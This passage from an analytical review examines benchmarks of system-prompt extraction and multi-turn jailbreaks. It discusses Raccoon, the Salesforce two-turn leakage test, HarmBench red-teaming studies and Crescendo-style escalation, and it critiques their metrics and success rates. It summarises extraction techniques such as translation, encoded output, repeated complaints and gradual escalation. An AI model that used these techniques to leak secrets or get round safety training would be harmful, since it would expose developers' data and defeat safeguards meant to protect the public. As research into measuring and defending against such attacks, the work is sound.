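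| Target model | Single, no defence (max) | Compound, no defence (max) | Single, defended (max) | Compound, defended (max) | Single, defended (average) | Compound, defended (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5-0613 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
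| GPT-3.5-1106 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5-0125 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without a defence, every model gave up most of its system prompts to at least one attack. Adding a defence helped some models much more than others. The highest success rate for a single attack fell from 0.99 to 0.03 on GPT-4-1106, but only from 0.95 to 0.90 on Llama-2-70b-chat. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained its 1106 models more heavily to follow safety instructions. This fits HarmBench's finding that the 1106 version of GPT-3.5 resisted human-written jailbreaks much better than the 0613 version. But the later 0125 version leaked about as much as 0613.

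When the models had a defence, the best compound attack scored higher than the best single attack on five of the seven models, although the difference on GPT-4-1106 was tiny. Compound attacks had a higher average score on only two models, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5-1106. This is partly because four of the ten compound attacks include payload splitting, which failed on every model except GPT-4-1106. The comparison of averages also favours single attacks, because each single category is scored on the best of three attacks, while each pair of categories seems to have only one. A good compound attack can therefore get past a defence that stops single attacks, but combining two attacks at random is often worse than using one.

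Longer defence templates gave better protection, and the longest stopped nearly every attack on GPT-4-1106. Length may not be the cause, since longer templates can also describe more kinds of attack.

Wang and colleagues also report that models with higher scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, were more susceptible. Their explanation is plausible, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's. But the correlation rests on seven points, three of which are versions of GPT-3.5, and with so few points it must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between general knowledge and leakage in 11 models, which is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.75. The relationship also can't hold once a defence is added, since GPT-4-1106, which followed complicated instructions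 best, then leaked least.

### Why the defended maximum isn't a worst case

For each defence template, Raccoon finds the attack that extracts the most system prompts. The defended maximum is the average of these 14 results. GPT-4-1106's score of 0.03 could mean that the best attack extracted 3% of the prompts under every template, or that 13 templates stopped every attack and the last let one extract 42%. In the second case, the average would greatly understate the risk to a developer who chose the last template. A developer who tests several templates and keeps the best one may do better than the average suggests.

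The maximum also describes only an attacker who uses the same attack on every prompt. If two attacks each extracted a different half of the prompts, the maximum would be 0.5, but someone who tried both would get every prompt. Raccoon doesn't report the share of prompts extracted by at least one of the 42 attacks, which would be at least as high as the maximum and probably higher.

Each of the 52 attacks is a fixed, single message, so it can't respond to a refusal or build on a partial answer. Raccoon therefore doesn't measure the effect of a second message, though researchers at Salesforce did so separately. Wang and colleagues collected 197 prompts from GPTs by hand, which suggests that a persistent person can do better than the fixed attacks, although perhaps few of those GPTs had a strong defence.

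Raccoon's targets are also simpler than many applications. They have no filter that checks the output for hidden text, and the benchmark doesn't test whether attacks can extract stored documents.

### Exact and approximate matching

The year before, Zhang and colleagues had measured leaks with two criteria. An exact match requires every sentence of the system prompt to appear word for word in the attacker's guess. An approximate match requires a ROUGE-L recall of at least 90%, which is stricter than Raccoon's 80%.

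The choice of criterion changed the results a great deal. Across three collections of prompts, the attacks extracted 46.7% of prompts from GPT-3.5 by the exact criterion and 87.5% by the approximate one. For Vicuna 1.5 13B, the rates were 42.5% and 94.2%. The approximate rate is probably closer to what matters, because a different capital letter or space can spoil an exact match. The choice of criterion also reverses some comparisons between models. GPT-4 looks more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 by the exact criterion (63.3% against 46.7%) but slightly less vulnerable by the approximate one (86.0% against 87.5%).

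Zhang and colleagues also addressed a problem that Raccoon leaves out. A real attacker can't check a response against the hidden prompt, and models can invent convincing fake ones. For most models, the researchers sent 105 different requests for each prompt and trained a small model to predict which response was right from how well the responses agreed. The attacker then submitted the top prediction as a single guess. When the predicted confidence was high, the guess was right more than 90% of the time for nearly all the models. Attackers can therefore often recognise a real leak, which makes the any-of-K rate relevant in practice.

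Output filters have the same weakness as ROUGE-L. In one experiment, a filter blocked any response that shared five consecutive words with the system prompt. It stopped all the original attacks on the first three models the researchers tried. But when they asked for the output in disguised form, they still extracted 68% to 80% of the prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, depending on the collection. The much weaker Alpaca 7B leaked almost nothing, because it couldn't disguise its output well enough. A test that checked only for matching words would have counted the filter as a success on both models.

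The researchers also used translation to extract prompts from commercial products. They could check one of the results because Anthropic employee Amanda Askell had posted a version of Claude 3's system prompt. The text they extracted lacked three sentences from the posted version and had one extra, and they got the same text through several languages. They suspect that Anthropic had changed the prompt since the post.

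### Prompts recovered from ordinary outputs

An attacker may be able to recover a system prompt without asking for it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a model, output2prompt, to reconstruct prompts from a target's normal answers. To recover hidden system prompts, they sent the application four requests that gave it no reason to refuse, such as asking it to describe itself, and collected 64 short outputs.

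Since the result is a reconstruction, they judged it mainly by meaning. They converted the original and the reconstruction into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured their cosine similarity, which is 100 on their scale if the lists point in the same direction. On short user prompts given to Llama 2 7B Chat, output2prompt averaged 96.7, although only 21.1% of its reconstructions were exact. The 96.7 is less impressive than it sounds, because a set of ordinary extraction attacks averaged 85.8 in the same test without a single exact match, so fairly poor reconstructions can score in the eighties.

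The method also depends on simple prompts. Li and colleagues tried it on 150 system prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens, with GPT-4o as the target. They scored each reconstruction by the share of the prompt's important terms it contained, such as tool names. Output2prompt averaged 0.3%, compared with 16.5% for a plain request and 30.9% for their own method, ExtraHerO, which reconstructs a prompt piece by piece.

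Their measure detects similarities in meaning that ROUGE-L misses, but it doesn't penalize invented content. In one example, ExtraHerO got a perfect score for a warehouse assistant's prompt even though its version added supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance. On ROUGE-L, ExtraHerO came third of six methods. Both rankings are defensible, because a few additions may not matter to a competitor copying a product but would matter to someone looking for the exact rules.

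A model can leak a secret even when it refuses to disclose it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. All eight refused every direct request. The researchers then gave the models unrelated, harmless tasks and trained decoders to guess the number from the outputs. With the most revealing tasks, they recovered Claude Opus 4.6's four-digit numbers 82% of the time. The best explanation seems to be that models avoid using a number they are protecting, so decoders can infer it from its absence.

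A detector that searches the text for the secret can't find this kind of leak. More detailed secrecy instructions also made the leak worse. When a long confidentiality policy replaced a single short sentence, accuracy per digit on Opus 4.6 rose from 5%, below the 10% expected from guessing, to 64%. Raccoon found that longer defences gave better protection, but it tested only attempts to get the text itself. The newer attack works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and the instructions single out the value. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, never leaked more than chance when the number had four or more digits.

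### Prompt-extraction tests of current models

Many newer tests hide a secret in the system prompt and check whether the model reveals it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one in which a malicious user tries to extract the secret. OpenAI reported regressions for gpt-5-main, its faster GPT-5 model, in the group of tests that includes this one.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, did this on a much larger scale. They gave a random 16-character code to 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, and told each model never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried one technique after another on the models that hadn't yet leaked. It got the code from 296 models, or 82%. Excluding 17 models that proved untestable, the rate was 86%.

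A random code detects leaks better than ROUGE-L in some ways. A model can't produce it by chance, and it usually stays the same when the surrounding text is translated. But the test still misses encoded or partial leaks, and a model might be less likely to reveal a customer's password than a meaningless code.

The 82% is the share of models on which at least one attempt succeeded. The number of attempts differs between models, since the agent stopped after one success and kept trying on the others. The catalogue also contains many old, small and role-play models, so the rate is weak evidence about the leading ones. Of the 300 successes (including four on models released later), 170 involved a language other than English. This doesn't show that changing language is the strongest technique, because the campaign began with translation and so used it on all the easy targets.

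Leading models can also leak if the attacker keeps trying. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their normal safeguards but no added defence. The attacks adapted over many rounds of ten attempts each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed all three hidden secrets and other parts of the prompt within ten rounds (up to 100 attempts). Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed at most the three secrets, and only after 300 rounds (about 3,000 attempts). A yes-or-no result would record all three models as failing without showing this difference in the number of attempts.

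Refusing a direct request is also weak evidence that a model will keep its prompt secret. Sahu and colleagues wrote 80 system prompts and kept the 46 that all seven of their target models protected when asked directly. They then asked for the same information in various file formats and encodings. Requests for some structured formats succeeded more than 90% of the time. Their language-model judge counted even a paraphrase or a fragment as a leak, so the rates aren't comparable with Raccoon's. The targets were also mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3 8B. But the starting rate was zero by design, so the increase clearly shows how much the form of a request can matter.

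Zheng and colleagues built JustAsk, an agent that learns which extraction techniques work on each target. They report 100% success on 41 commercial models. For most of these, nobody outside the company knows the true system prompt, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers. In tests with known prompts, this consistency closely tracked accuracy. But a model without a hidden prompt could also describe itself consistently, using what it learned in training. The researchers classified only 2% of the extracted prompts as word for word, and 68% as containing little beyond a basic identity and general guidelines. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. The 100% is better read as the share of models that gave a stable description of themselves.

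Zheng and colleagues also tried Raccoon's attacks on newer models, using one known prompt of 1,168 tokens and three attempts per method. The table gives the highest cosine similarity to the true prompt, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Target model | Raccoon | JustAsk |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.950 | 0.752 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.941 | 0.812 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.757 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o | 0.701 | 0.727 |

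They correctly emphasise that Raccoon's fixed attacks got worse on better-protected models while JustAsk remained steady, but Raccoon still had the higher average (0.84 against 0.76), and JustAsk won only on GPT-4o. JustAsk may need more attempts to learn what works, since its score on Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 0.889 with ten attempts. The comparison uses a single prompt, so it can't establish which method is better in general, but it does show that attacks from 2024 still worked well on some models released later.

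Defences seem to help less in these tests than they did for GPT-4-1106. On GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, the average similarity fell from 0.719 without a defence to 0.676 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and to 0.587 with a detailed description of known attacks. These reductions of 6% and 18% are not directly comparable with Raccoon's drop from 0.99 to 0.03, because the scales are different. Even a vague description of a helpful assistant has some similarity to most system prompts, so the similarity score may never come near zero, whereas a success rate based on matching text can.

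Developers now train models to rank the system prompt above the user when their instructions conflict. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026), an OpenAI paper, treats prompt extraction as one such conflict. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in its tests of this ranking. These tests cover every kind of attempt by a user to override higher instructions, not just prompt extraction. If the same rate applied to each extraction attempt, and attempts were independent, an attacker who made 3,000 of them would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

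Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce important rules with ordinary software outside the model. If an application follows this advice, a competitor can still copy its carefully written instructions, but a leak won't expose passwords or disable safeguards.

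## Multi-turn jailbreaks tested on HarmBench requests

Raccoon and HarmBench both use single-message attacks, but people normally use a chatbot in a conversation. Tests that allow conversations often report much higher attack success rates. This may be because the conversation itself weakens the model's safeguards, or because the attacker gets more attempts.

### Thirty minutes with a defended model

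Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red teamers test four defended models in multi-turn conversations, using 240 of HarmBench's standard and contextual requests. Most of the red teamers had already tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. All were native English speakers with a university degree, and at least six worked on each defence.

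Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, with no limit on messages and a choice of three temperatures. If the first person got only part of the requested content, a second started over without seeing the earlier attempt. A third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success.

All four defences protect Llama 3 8B Instruct. RR and CYGNET alter the model's internal activity to suppress harmful output, LAT trains it against disturbances to that activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. The table gives the percentage of requests on which attacks succeeded.

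| Defence | People | Any of the six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt. Even without CYGNET, the results show that a defence that stops most automated attacks may still fail against a skilled person.

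These results are much weaker evidence about conversations, because the human and automated attacks differed in more than the number of turns. The people could also change the temperature and try many times. Their successful conversations, including some from a separate biology test, averaged about five messages, while an average success on HarmBench took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence. Some of that time probably went on attempts missing from the final conversations, since several participants described starting over or returning to an earlier point after a refusal.

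Li and colleagues acknowledge that the table isn't a one-to-one comparison. They found that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but this doesn't show how many of the same requests a person could have got through with separate single-message attempts. They suggest restricting people to one turn as a future experiment.

Some of the study's choices lowered the human success rates. A real attacker could spend more than half an hour on the one request that matters to them. A human success also had to pass a reviewer and then GPT-4o, which rejected 6% to 12% of the conversations that people had approved.

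### Conversations against repeated attempts

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang et al., 2025) compares conversations with repeated single-turn attempts to test the sceptical view that multi-turn jailbreaks succeed mainly because the attacker gets more tries. This view is plausible, because Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating plain requests to Llama 2 could achieve a lot on its own.

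*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of turns by sending the same attack as a single prompt and as a conversation. The average success rate was 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations, but the difference was larger on some models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, no attack worked only as a conversation, while a third worked only as a single prompt. The Claude percentages match 5 and 1 out of 12, so the counts may have been small. Still, a developer who tested only one form would probably miss some attacks that work in the other.

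*M2S* (2025) merged multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, which did as well as the original conversations or better. This suggests that spreading the text over several turns can add little once the attacker has found the right text. Finding it may still take a conversation, because the attacker learns from the model's answers.

A test from August 2026 suggests the opposite. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) compared three approaches on four models: asking once, repeating the request with small changes in the same chat after each refusal, and FITD ("foot in the door"), which starts with harmless questions and escalates. The repeated-request and FITD conversations were of similar length.

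| Target model | Ask once (%) | Repeat in the same chat (%) | Escalate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Repeating the request in the same chat barely helped, so the number of messages can't explain why escalation succeeded here. But this is a poor substitute for asking again in a new chat, because the earlier refusals stay in the model's input and may make another refusal more likely. A fair comparison would use the same number of single-turn attempts, each in a new chat and preferably with a good attack.

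The same researchers also kept the conversation length fixed and changed the order of the questions, using another attack on AdvBench requests. On Llama 3, steadily escalating questions succeeded on 82% of requests, compared with 48% for questions in random order and 46% for mild questions throughout. On Vicuna 7B, escalating and mild questions each succeeded on 96%, compared with 24% for random order. The content and order of the questions therefore mattered in these tests, although the best arrangement depended on the target model.

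*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) matches single-turn and multi-turn attacks more closely. It allows conversations up to five turns and gives single-turn attacks roughly as many calls to the target, so PAIR gets five. This controls for attempts but not for computation, because the target has to process the earlier exchanges again at each turn.

*MultiBreak*, by contrast, compares conversations with newly generated single prompts for the same harmful goals, and groups them by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed. It reports that conversations succeed more often and that more turns help. The comparison seems to favour conversations, since these were already known to have worked on some model.

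### Does each answer become less safe?

An any-turn success rate can only rise as a conversation gets longer. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, avoided this by measuring the share of safe answers separately at each point in the conversation and continuing the conversation after the first failure. They tested three open models, each against a second copy of itself that played a persistent user. Between 85% and 100% of first answers were safe, depending on the model and request. By the sixth answer the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%.

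If every answer had the same independent chance of being unsafe, these rates would have stayed level, so something about the conversation must matter. The model may gradually weaken, but failures that persist could also explain the change. Suppose a model that has given only safe answers so far has a 10% chance of failing at each turn, however long the chat has lasted, and that all its answers after a failure are unsafe. Only 53% of its sixth answers would be safe ($0.9^6$), even though its chance of a first failure never rose. To separate these explanations, a tester could report how often a model fails at each turn *among conversations in which it hasn't failed yet*.

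Salmani and Lewis found that the simulated user's messages became less openly harmful later in the chat, while the target's answers kept getting more harmful. This fits their explanation that earlier concessions encourage new ones. However, they used only two requests, and one classifier, Llama Guard, judged both sides. Llama Guard may have missed harmful intent in follow-up questions that look innocent on their own.

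On the present evidence, a multi-turn jailbreak can work better than a series of separate attempts, especially when the conversation escalates. The size of the advantage is unclear, and it can't be determined from the success rates of 52% to 88% that people achieved against the four defences.

### Recorded and live conversations

A single-turn benchmark can send every model the same input. In a conversation, the target's answers become part of the next input, so two models given the same opening message may soon receive different inputs.

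With the model trained to refuse questions about paper boats, a user might first ask how to make a paper hat, get instructions, and then ask how to turn "that hat" into a boat. A second model may refuse to explain the hat. If a benchmark still sends the recorded follow-up, the message refers to a hat the second model never explained, and the model may ask which hat the user means. A judge would record a safe answer, although a live attacker would have changed the question.

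Testers can deal with this in three ways, each of which measures something different.

*Replaying everything* means giving the new model the recorded conversation, including another model's answers, and judging only its next reply. Every target gets the same input, and repeating the test takes little compute. But the target has to continue from concessions it may never have made. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, built a benchmark this way from HarmBench's 200 standard requests. They checked whether conversations worked better on the model that had supplied the answers and saw no notable difference. The check covered one attack and four small open models, so it's only mild reassurance about other attacks and models.

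Their results also show how much a replay benchmark depends on the choice of conversations. Conversations chosen at random from their collection had an average success rate of 46.0% on ten other models, but the average was as high as 78.1% when they favoured conversations that had worked on several of the small models.

Replaying only the user's side keeps the attacker's messages fixed but lets the target write its own answers. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of whether models can spot rental scams, does this with the scammer's messages. The conversation no longer contains another model's mistakes, and every target faces the same pressure. However, the messages can't respond to what the target says, and *SAGE* (2025) warns that fixed scripts can produce incoherent conversations.

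*A live attacker* reads each answer before writing the next message. This method is the closest of the three to real misuse, and the only one that measures how well a defence holds up against someone trying to get around it. But each target gets a different test, so a model may look safer because the attacker was unlucky. Later researchers may also be unable to repeat the result if the attacking model has changed.

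The designs can complement each other. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a medical safety benchmark, uses three: fixed four-turn conversations, a version that keeps the order of tactics but rewrites each follow-up, and a fully live attacker. Comparing the three should indicate how much adaptation adds. In applications that retrieve documents, the retrieved passages can also change from turn to turn, so fixing the user messages doesn't fix the whole input.

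### Turn limits, restarts and the attacker

The same number of turns can represent very different amounts of effort, because an attacker may be able to retry a message, restart the conversation, or backtrack (delete a refused exchange and continue from an earlier point). The final transcript may then show five turns with no refusals, even though the attacker sent the target 30 messages. A benchmark should therefore limit and report the total number of messages sent, including deleted ones.

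Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured the effect of such limits with five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. They first gave each attack its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges, and then a common limit of ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three automated judges all agreed. These are the success rates on GPT-4o, in percent:

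| Attack | Original limits, own judge | Common limits, own judge | Common limits, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5 | 80.5 | 44.7 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 59.8 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 19.5 |

Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually, moved from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker lost more than half its success rate when it could no longer restart with a new approach. The limits lowered FITD's success rate only a little, but the stricter judging removed most of it. This is a reason for caution about the 71% that Li, Wulianghai and colleagues report for the same attack on the same model. Requiring three judges to agree can also discard real successes, so the last column isn't necessarily the true rate.

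Zhang, Wei and colleagues also tested restarts directly. Repeated random runs of Crescendo's single strategy eventually did about as well as XTeaming's list of deliberately varied strategies. In this test at least, rerunning the conversation provided much of the benefit of planned variety.

Benchmarks must hold the attacker's skill constant too. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also ran Crescendo against GPT-4o on HarmBench requests, with up to 20 messages per run. Crescendo succeeded on 4.4% of requests in one run and 6.7% within five runs, compared with 79.3% within ten exchanges in the other study. The two studies used different judges and selections of requests, and probably different attacking models, so neither rate alone measures how dangerous Crescendo is. A more capable attacking model isn't always better, since Crescendo's five-run rate was 12.2%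 with a smaller one.

Novikova and colleagues count deleted messages towards the limit, which makes their comparison of attacks unusually fair. Their attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 24.4% of requests in a single run, while the best of the older attacks reached 15.6% with five runs. Extra attempts can't explain that lead, but it may partly reflect chance, since the percentages suggest that only about 90 requests were tested. The comparison also covers only multi-turn attacks, so it doesn't show how either would compare with repeated single-message attempts.

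A label such as ASR@5 may not make clear whether the limit was on attempts or turns. ASR@5 is usually the share of requests for which at least one of five attempts succeeds. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, the number after the @ is the conversation length in turns.

### One set of conversations, several rates

Even when the conversations are finished, the success rate depends on which answers count. Suppose an attacker has ten conversations of five turns each, one per request:

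| Conversations | What the target does | Last answer only | Any answer | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gives harmful help in the last answer | Success | Success | Success |
| 3 | Gives harmful help in the third answer, then refuses | Failure | Success | Success |
| 1 | Gives five answers that are harmful only when combined | Failure | Failure | Success |
| 3 | Gives no harmful help | Failure | Failure | Failure |
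| Success rate | | 30% | 60% | 70% |

The share of individual answers that are harmful is lower still, at 6 of 50, or 12%.

The gap between scoring the last answer and scoring any answer can be larger in practice. In one of the escalation schedules that Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tried on Qwen2, the success rates over four rounds were 36%, 90%, 18% and 10%. Scoring only the last round would give 10%, while counting a success in any round would give at least 90%.

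Counting any answer is usually the better choice for measuring risk, because an attacker who gets what they wanted keeps it even if the model refuses the next message. But checking every answer also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Li and colleagues checked every answer only in conversations that a person had already accepted, so stray errors by GPT-4o couldn't add successes.

A judge must read the whole conversation to catch help spread over several answers, but it then also sees the attacker's messages and may count harmful text that the attacker supplied. Li and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts on the automated attacks and found that it often accepted answers that only repeated the passage supplied with a contextual request. A judge that reads whole conversations therefore needs instructions to count only what the target added.

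An average over many kinds of attack can hide which kinds succeed more often over multiple turns. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an AI agent to make unauthorised payments. Attacks with forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. In the other six categories, using multiple turns made little or no difference. The test covers payments rather than harmful answers, but a jailbreak benchmark could also report results by category, so that developers would know which kind of conversation to defend against.

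## The Salesforce two-turn leakage test

Testing whether a follow-up message weakens a model's defenses is easier with leakage than with jailbreaks, because the tester can check each response against the hidden text and send every model the same follow-up. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues at the software company Salesforce ran such a test in March 2024. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, they report that the average leakage rate rose from 17.7% on the first message to 86.2% on the second.

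### An assistant with two documents

The target is a simple RAG assistant. Its input contains a few task instructions (be concise, stay consistent with the sources), two retrieved documents and the user's question. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 documents from each of four domains: recent BBC news, stock-market articles, summaries of US bills, and medical research papers. They cut each document to about 100 words and had GPT-4 write one question about it. They gave all 800 questions to ten models, seven commercial and three with public weights.

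The first message contains the question and a request to output the instructions and documents. The second says the model failed to do this and repeats the request. The researchers wrote the second message in advance, so it says this even if the model has just leaked everything. A response counts as a leak if it reveals the instructions, the documents or both, and the researchers calculate a separate leak rate for each turn.

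The basic version of the test measures how readily a model repeats its input when the instructions don't tell it to keep anything secret. This makes leaking easier than it would be in many products. The user's question also seems to arrive in the same message as the developer's instructions, so the model has little way to tell who wrote which part.

| Target model | First turn (%) | Second turn (%) |
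|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3 | 27.1 | 99.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 19.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.6 | 99.9 |
| Command XL | 10.2 | 98.0 |
| Command R | 13.6 | 97.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.8 | 97.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 22.6 | 96.1 |

The published averages match these figures only without Claude 1.3, which the researchers seem to have left out by accident. Including it would raise the averages slightly, to 18.6% and 87.6%.

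GPT-4 changed the most. It looked by far the safest model after one message but tied for the worst after two, so a single-turn test would have given a misleading ranking.

Extra tries can't explain a rise of this size. If each message had an independent 17.7% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in two messages would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.177)^2 \approx 0.32$$

The expected figure would be even lower if the chance varied between models and questions. The 86.2% also covers only second responses, so strictly it should be compared with 17.7%, the expected leak rate for another independent try. For GPT-4, two independent tries at 1.6% would produce a leak in about 3% of conversations.

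Gemini's smaller rise seems to come mostly from a filter. On the second turn it leaked in 96.5% of conversations about news, 53.0% about finance, 20.5% about bills and 3.0% about medicine. Agarwal and colleagues found that Google's interface was blocking responses, particularly medical ones. The sample error in their paper has the code Google uses for text that copies existing sources too closely. That would fit the pattern, since the filter is less likely to check against news articles from two months before the test than against older medical papers. If so, the 43.2% is a poor measure of how readily Gemini itself leaks, and a paraphrase might have passed the filter.

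Counting only the second response also understates how often Gemini leaked. In the medical conversations, 29.0% of first responses leaked. If a leak on either turn counts, the average leak rate across domains is at least 51%, which is the average of the higher turn's rate in each domain.

### What the detector counts as a leak

Agarwal and colleagues detect leaks with ROUGE-L recall, which Raccoon also uses, and apply it separately to the instructions and the documents. They set the threshold at 0.90, following Zhang and colleagues. To check the detector, they labelled 200 responses by hand, 100 from each turn.

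The detector found every leak in both samples, for a recall of 1.0. Its precision was 0.96 on the second turn but only 0.64 on the first, so more than a third of the first-turn responses it flagged weren't leaks. GPT-4, tested as an alternative judge, had the same first-turn precision and missed about a fifth of the leaks.

The paper's discussion of limitations says that the low first-turn precision probably makes the test underestimate leakage. It should do the opposite, because low precision means false alarms. Multiplying the reported rate by precision and dividing by recall gives

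$$0.177 \times \frac{0.64}{1.0} \approx 0.11$$

The true first-turn rate may be lower still. The paper also reports a balanced accuracy of 0.92, which is the average of the detector's recall and the share of harmless responses that it correctly passes. With a recall of 1.0, that share must be 0.84, so the false positive rate is about 16%. The correction from the two error rates then gives

$$\frac{0.177 - 0.16}{1.0 - 0.16} \approx 0.02$$

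The two estimates, 11% and 2%, disagree because the labelled sample wasn't typical. The published figures fit a sample of 100 with about 22 real leaks and 12 false alarms, so the detector flagged about 34% of it, twice the rate in the full test. Precision falls when real leaks are rarer, so 11% looks too high. But the 2% depends on a false positive rate of 16%, which was estimated from about 78 responses and clearly varies between models. The detector flagged only 1.6% of GPT-4's first responses, so it can't have wrongly flagged 16% of them.

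On the second turn, the same two corrections give 83% and 81%. The detector's errors therefore make the rise between turns look smaller than it was.

The false alarms may occur partly because the assistant is supposed to pass on what the documents contain, so a long answer that follows them closely could contain most of their words in order. Agarwal and colleagues don't say which part of the prompt caused the false alarms, but GPT-3.5's results fit this explanation. The detector flagged 227 of GPT-3.5's first responses, and in 225 of those it found the documents but not the instructions.

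### Leaked instructions and leaked documents

Many leakage tests check only whether the system prompt leaks. Scoring the two parts separately shows whether one leaks more often than the other. The table gives the share of responses that revealed each part, including responses that revealed both.

| Target models | Instructions, first turn (%) | Documents, first turn (%) | Instructions, second turn (%) | Documents, second turn (%) |
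|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 10.4 | 13.4 | 79.3 | 73.2 |
| Public weights | 5.6 | 15.8 | 77.5 | 80.3 |

On the first turn, models, especially those with public weights, leaked documents more often than instructions. The gap nearly closed on the second turn because about two thirds of the responses revealed everything. Models still differed a lot. Command R leaked only the instructions in 308 of its 800 second-turn responses, while GPT-4 did so in five.

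The first-turn gap is weak evidence that models protect instructions better than documents. If the false alarms come mainly from answers that follow the documents closely, they would inflate only the document figures.

The documents changed with each of the 800 questions, but the instructions were always the same short, generic text, so the figures for instructions also reflect only one prompt. Raccoon tested 197 system prompts, and its results would be a better guide to how leakage varies with the prompt.

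The harm from leaking a document depends on what it contains besides the information the user asked for. Giving a user a company's whole refund policy when they ask about it does little harm, but if the retrieved page also names customers who complained, the answer should leave those names out. The Salesforce documents came from public collections, so the test can't distinguish harmless leaks from harmful ones. It also fixes the two documents for each conversation, so it doesn't measure how much of a document store an attacker could collect by asking many questions.

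### Taking the two messages apart

The full attack combines an earlier attempt, a complaint and a repeated request. Agarwal and colleagues tested four combinations on 50 questions from each domain. The table gives the second-turn leakage rates, in percent.

| Attack | Average | GPT-4 | Command R | Gemini | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint only, no earlier attempt | 21.0 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
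| Complaint and request, no earlier attempt | 57.5 | 46.0 | 64.5 | 42.0 | 21.5 |
| Request only, after an earlier attempt | 47.2 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 53.0 | 78.0 |
| Complaint and request, after an earlier attempt | 86.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 71.0 |

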